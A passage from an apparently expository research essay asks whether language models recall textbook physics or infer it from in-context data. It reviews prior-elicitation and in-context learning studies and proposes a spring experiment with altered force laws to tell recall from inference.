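The models often treated 64 flips as if there were far fewer or far more. Depending on the model, the 64 flips were worth between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, the 64 flips were worth 58 to 67 with either kind of prompt.

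Li and colleagues also steered models towards the answer that a long record of flips would produce. In two models with about 8 billion weights, 16 new flips undid the steering, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. The steering gave the models the answer without the resistance to new data that a long record would provide. Steering a model towards a textbook value of g may likewise not give it the resistance that a textbook prior would. This result doesn't refute Bigelow and colleagues, because the tasks and steering procedures differ.

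The same experiments show that a study can mislead if it only has a model continue a series. Llama-3.1-8B's probability for the next flip followed a record of 64 flips with a slope of 0.74, but it barely responded when the prompt stated the coin's bias (a slope of 0.01). When the researchers instead asked the smaller models how many heads to expect in a hundred tosses, their answers followed the stated bias and depended little on the record. This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues found that actual flips outweighed a stated bias. It also means that a model could seem unaffected by a stated law of motion because researchers looked only at its continuations.

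### Getting a model to reveal its prior

Researchers could also try to measure the prior directly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method that psychologists use on people. To apply it to gravity, researchers would pick a value of g, simulate a few noisy readings, and ask the model to estimate g from them. They would then simulate new readings from the model's estimate, ask again in a fresh prompt, and repeat this many times. If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, its answers eventually become draws from its prior, whatever the starting value. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains with GPT-4 in each of their experiments.

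The condition about random draws matters because a model that always answers with its best estimate can make its prior for g look much narrower than it is. If such a model gives equal weight to its prior and to the readings, the variance of its answers settles at a third of the prior's true variance. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits the method for this reason and distinguishes random from deterministic answers.

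Asking a model to state its prior is simpler, but the stated prior may not be the one it uses. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked language models for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a linear formula, using 100 different wordings of the task. They also had the models predict outputs for random inputs without any data, and worked out which coefficients those predictions implied. The priors implied by the predictions were less informative than the stated ones. When the prompt included data, the models did not consistently follow Bayes' rule on real datasets, most of them medical. So a model that correctly states g as 9.81 m/s² may still use a much vaguer prior when it predicts the motion of a falling object.

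A stated prior can also come from the variable names. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) includes a useful control in which the prompt replaces every name with a code and omits the description of the data.

### Four questions about a discovery

These methods make it possible to replace "recalled or discovered?" with questions that experiments can answer:

| Question | Measurement | Result that would count against a discovery |
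|---|---|---|
| At which level was the physics stored? | Forecast errors as researchers alter the constants, then the law, then the family of laws | With plenty of data, errors stay large for every law outside the textbooks |
| Does the model causally use the quantity? | Change in the forecast when researchers replace the quantity's value inside the network | The forecast ignores the new value, or responds as much to random edits |
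| Does the estimate move with evidence at the right rate? | Estimates at several amounts of data, noise levels and degrees of conflict with the textbook | The estimate hardly moves between 4 and 64 readings, or one noisy reading overturns it |
| Does the law carry over to new tasks? | Answers to new questions that depend on the same law | The model continues the series well but gets these questions wrong |

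How much of the physics a model has already stored determines what it could have discovered. If it already had the law of constant acceleration, it can discover the value of g on a new planet but not the law itself. People may reasonably disagree about whether finding a constant counts as a discovery, but they can at least agree on what the model found.

Whether a model causally uses a quantity matters only for claims about that quantity. If editing a model's representation of energy doesn't change its predictions as expected, that counts against the claim that the model discovered energy, but not against the claim that it inferred how the system moves. A successful edit may also have several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as another identifiability problem. Testing a network with more kinds of question helps single out one explanation, but this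 gets harder as more kinds of explanation are allowed. The paper suggests choosing the questions that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

Researchers should estimate a model's prior in some conditions and use it to predict the others, as Bigelow and colleagues did with steering strengths, because almost any rate of updating can look right if they choose the prior afterwards. A less demanding test is whether the prior's influence changes in the right direction. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate lengths, positions and distances. They blurred the images, warned the models about noise or showed them more past trials, all of which should make a Bayesian predictor rely more on its prior. More accurate models generally adapted better, though not always. GPT-5 Mini read distances almost perfectly from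 text, but gave too much weight to the less reliable image when it had both.

To test whether a law carries over to a new case, researchers can give a model a series of measurements of a swinging pendulum and then ask how long one swing would take if the string were twice as long. The model could not answer by copying earlier stretches of the series. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe has a similar purpose, but it changes the model's weights. A test of in-context learning has to put the new question in the same prompt as the measurements.

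### A better spring experiment

Song and colleagues' experiment with masses on springs could not answer most of these questions, because every series followed textbook mechanics and every prompt named the system. A better version could use one mass on one spring and show the model four releases from rest, each from a different distance. The model would continue the fourth release, then forecast a fifth that starts twice as far out as the farthest of those four.

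Half of the springs would follow the ordinary law, with force proportional to the distance from the rest point. In the other half, the force would grow as the distance to the power 2.5. A power of 1.5 or 3 would be a poor choice, because physicists use 1.5 for elastic spheres pressed together and 3 for a standard nonlinear oscillator.

Even very short series can reveal the altered law. Suppose a mass released at 1.000 is at 0.980 one step later. Released at 2.000, it would next be at 1.96 on an ordinary spring but at about 1.89 on the altered one. The law also determines how the period depends on the size of the swing:

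period ∝ swing^((1 − exponent)/2)

An ordinary spring has an exponent of 1, so its period doesn't depend on the size of the swing. With an exponent of 2.5, doubling the swing shortens the period by 41%. Copying an earlier release would give the wrong period, so the fifth release would test whether the law carries over.

The prompt for each series would either leave the system undescribed, call it an ordinary spring, or state the altered law. Each description would be true of one kind of spring and false of the other, so the researchers could change the model's prior without changing the digits. The altered springs with a true description would also be an essential control. If a model can't forecast them even when the prompt states the law, it probably can't do the calculation, and its other failures are weak evidence about recall.

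The experiment would also need series that look similar but don't come from a spring. A wave that falls slowly and rises quickly can be just as smooth and periodic, but no force that depends only on position could produce it, because under such a force the return journey mirrors the outward one. Copying should work equally well on both kinds of series, while a bias towards mechanics should help only on the springs.

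Finally, the prompts would come in three lengths, with 4, 16 or 64 readings per release. Three kinds of series, three descriptions and three lengths make 27 conditions. With 500 series in each condition, there would be 13,500 prompts.

The table shows what three kinds of predictor would do. The first always applies the ordinary spring law and uses the readings only to fit its constants. The second chooses from a list of known laws with exponents of 1, 2 and 3. The third can infer any exponent, as well as patterns that follow no force law.

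| Test | Recall of the ordinary law | Selection among known laws | Open-ended inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spring, no description | Succeeds if the digits alone trigger recall | Succeeds after a few readings | Succeeds, but may need more readings |
| Altered spring, described as ordinary | Error stays large at every length | Error falls, then levels off | Error keeps falling |
| Exponent implied by the forecast, long prompts | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |
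| Period when the altered spring's swing doubles | Unchanged | 29% or 50% shorter | 41% shorter |
| Lopsided wave | Fails | Fails | Succeeds once the prompt shows a full cycle |

The researchers could calculate the implied exponent from the first step of the fifth release. If the mass moved 0.11 in the first step from a distance of 2, and the model predicts 0.44 from a distance of 4, then doubling the distance quadruples the movement, which implies an exponent of 2. Plotting this exponent against the number of readings, with and without the false description, would show how many more readings the model needs to reach the same exponent when it is given the false description. Given what Li and colleagues found, the researchers should also ask the model to state the exponent in words.

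Testing at a single length could be misleading. While a predictor with the fixed list still gives weight to both 2 and 3, its average may be close to 2.5, like the memorising predictor's early estimate of the slope. A real model could also fit different columns at different lengths without any change of mechanism, much as the earlier predictor of g seemed to switch from recall to inference.

The researchers would then look in the activations for the energy per unit of mass, which the motion determines, rather than the total energy, which also depends on the mass. With 500 different energies, instead of the 20 in Song and colleagues' experiment, the 30 highest correlations arising by chance among 5,120 coordinates would be only about 0.12 to 0.17.

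To test whether the model uses the energy, researchers would replace the energy value with one from another series, along every direction in which a probe can find it. Over a long forecast, doubling the energy should make the swing 41% larger on an ordinary spring and 22% larger on the altered one. As controls, they would make edits along random directions and replace a meaningless number that, like energy, stays fixed within each series. They should also use pairs of series with the same swing but different stiffness, because an edit that carries over only the swing would then change nothing.

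None of the three predictors has to compute the energy, so the intervention can't distinguish between them. But the size of its effect could be informative. If doubling the energy enlarged the altered spring's swing by 41%, as the ordinary law predicts, the model would probably be applying that law to the altered spring too.

### The case for keeping the old distinction

Someone who just wants to know whether to trust a forecast may reasonably prefer a simpler test than a factorial experiment with interventions, such as the one in *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024). Nafar and colleagues asked GPT-4 and two other models to predict quantities such as the price of a used car, using prompts that gave the real names of the variables, replaced the names with codes, or kept the names but gave random outputs in the examples. The models did consistently better with names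 than with codes, which suggests that they used stored knowledge. Random outputs hurt more as the number of examples grew, so the models were also learning from the examples. The paper describes a spectrum between retrieval and learning, and suggests that users can move a model along it by changing the prompt.

The distinction between recall and in-context inference is useful as a rough guide because both extremes exist. A model can replay a stored table from memory, or it can work out an arbitrary code mostly from the examples it is given. Hiding the names is also easy, and a large drop in accuracy is a good reason to be cautious about the model's results on systems that have no familiar names.

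However, a forecast often can't be divided into an amount from each source, as the idea of a spectrum suggests it could be. Ma, Chen and colleagues also tested five language models on 20 scientific datasets, measuring accuracy by R², where 0 is the score for always predicting the average and 1 is perfect. The median R² was −0.335 with names but no examples, about 0 with five examples but no names, and 0.346 with both. Adding the names to the examples therefore improved the score by 0.343, and adding the examples to the names improved it by 0.681. Together these gains are far larger than the final score, so they can't be each source's share of it. Neither source alone was noticeably better than predicting the average, perhaps because the names suggest which variables matter and the examples supply the scale.

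How much the names helped also depended on how much data the prompt contained. With 100 examples they added only 0.04, although the models and their stored knowledge were the same. "Mostly recall" therefore describes, at best, how a model behaves with a particular prompt. If a model loses most of its accuracy without the names, its user should give it more data before trusting it with an unfamiliar system, but can't conclude that it inferred nothing from the data it already had.
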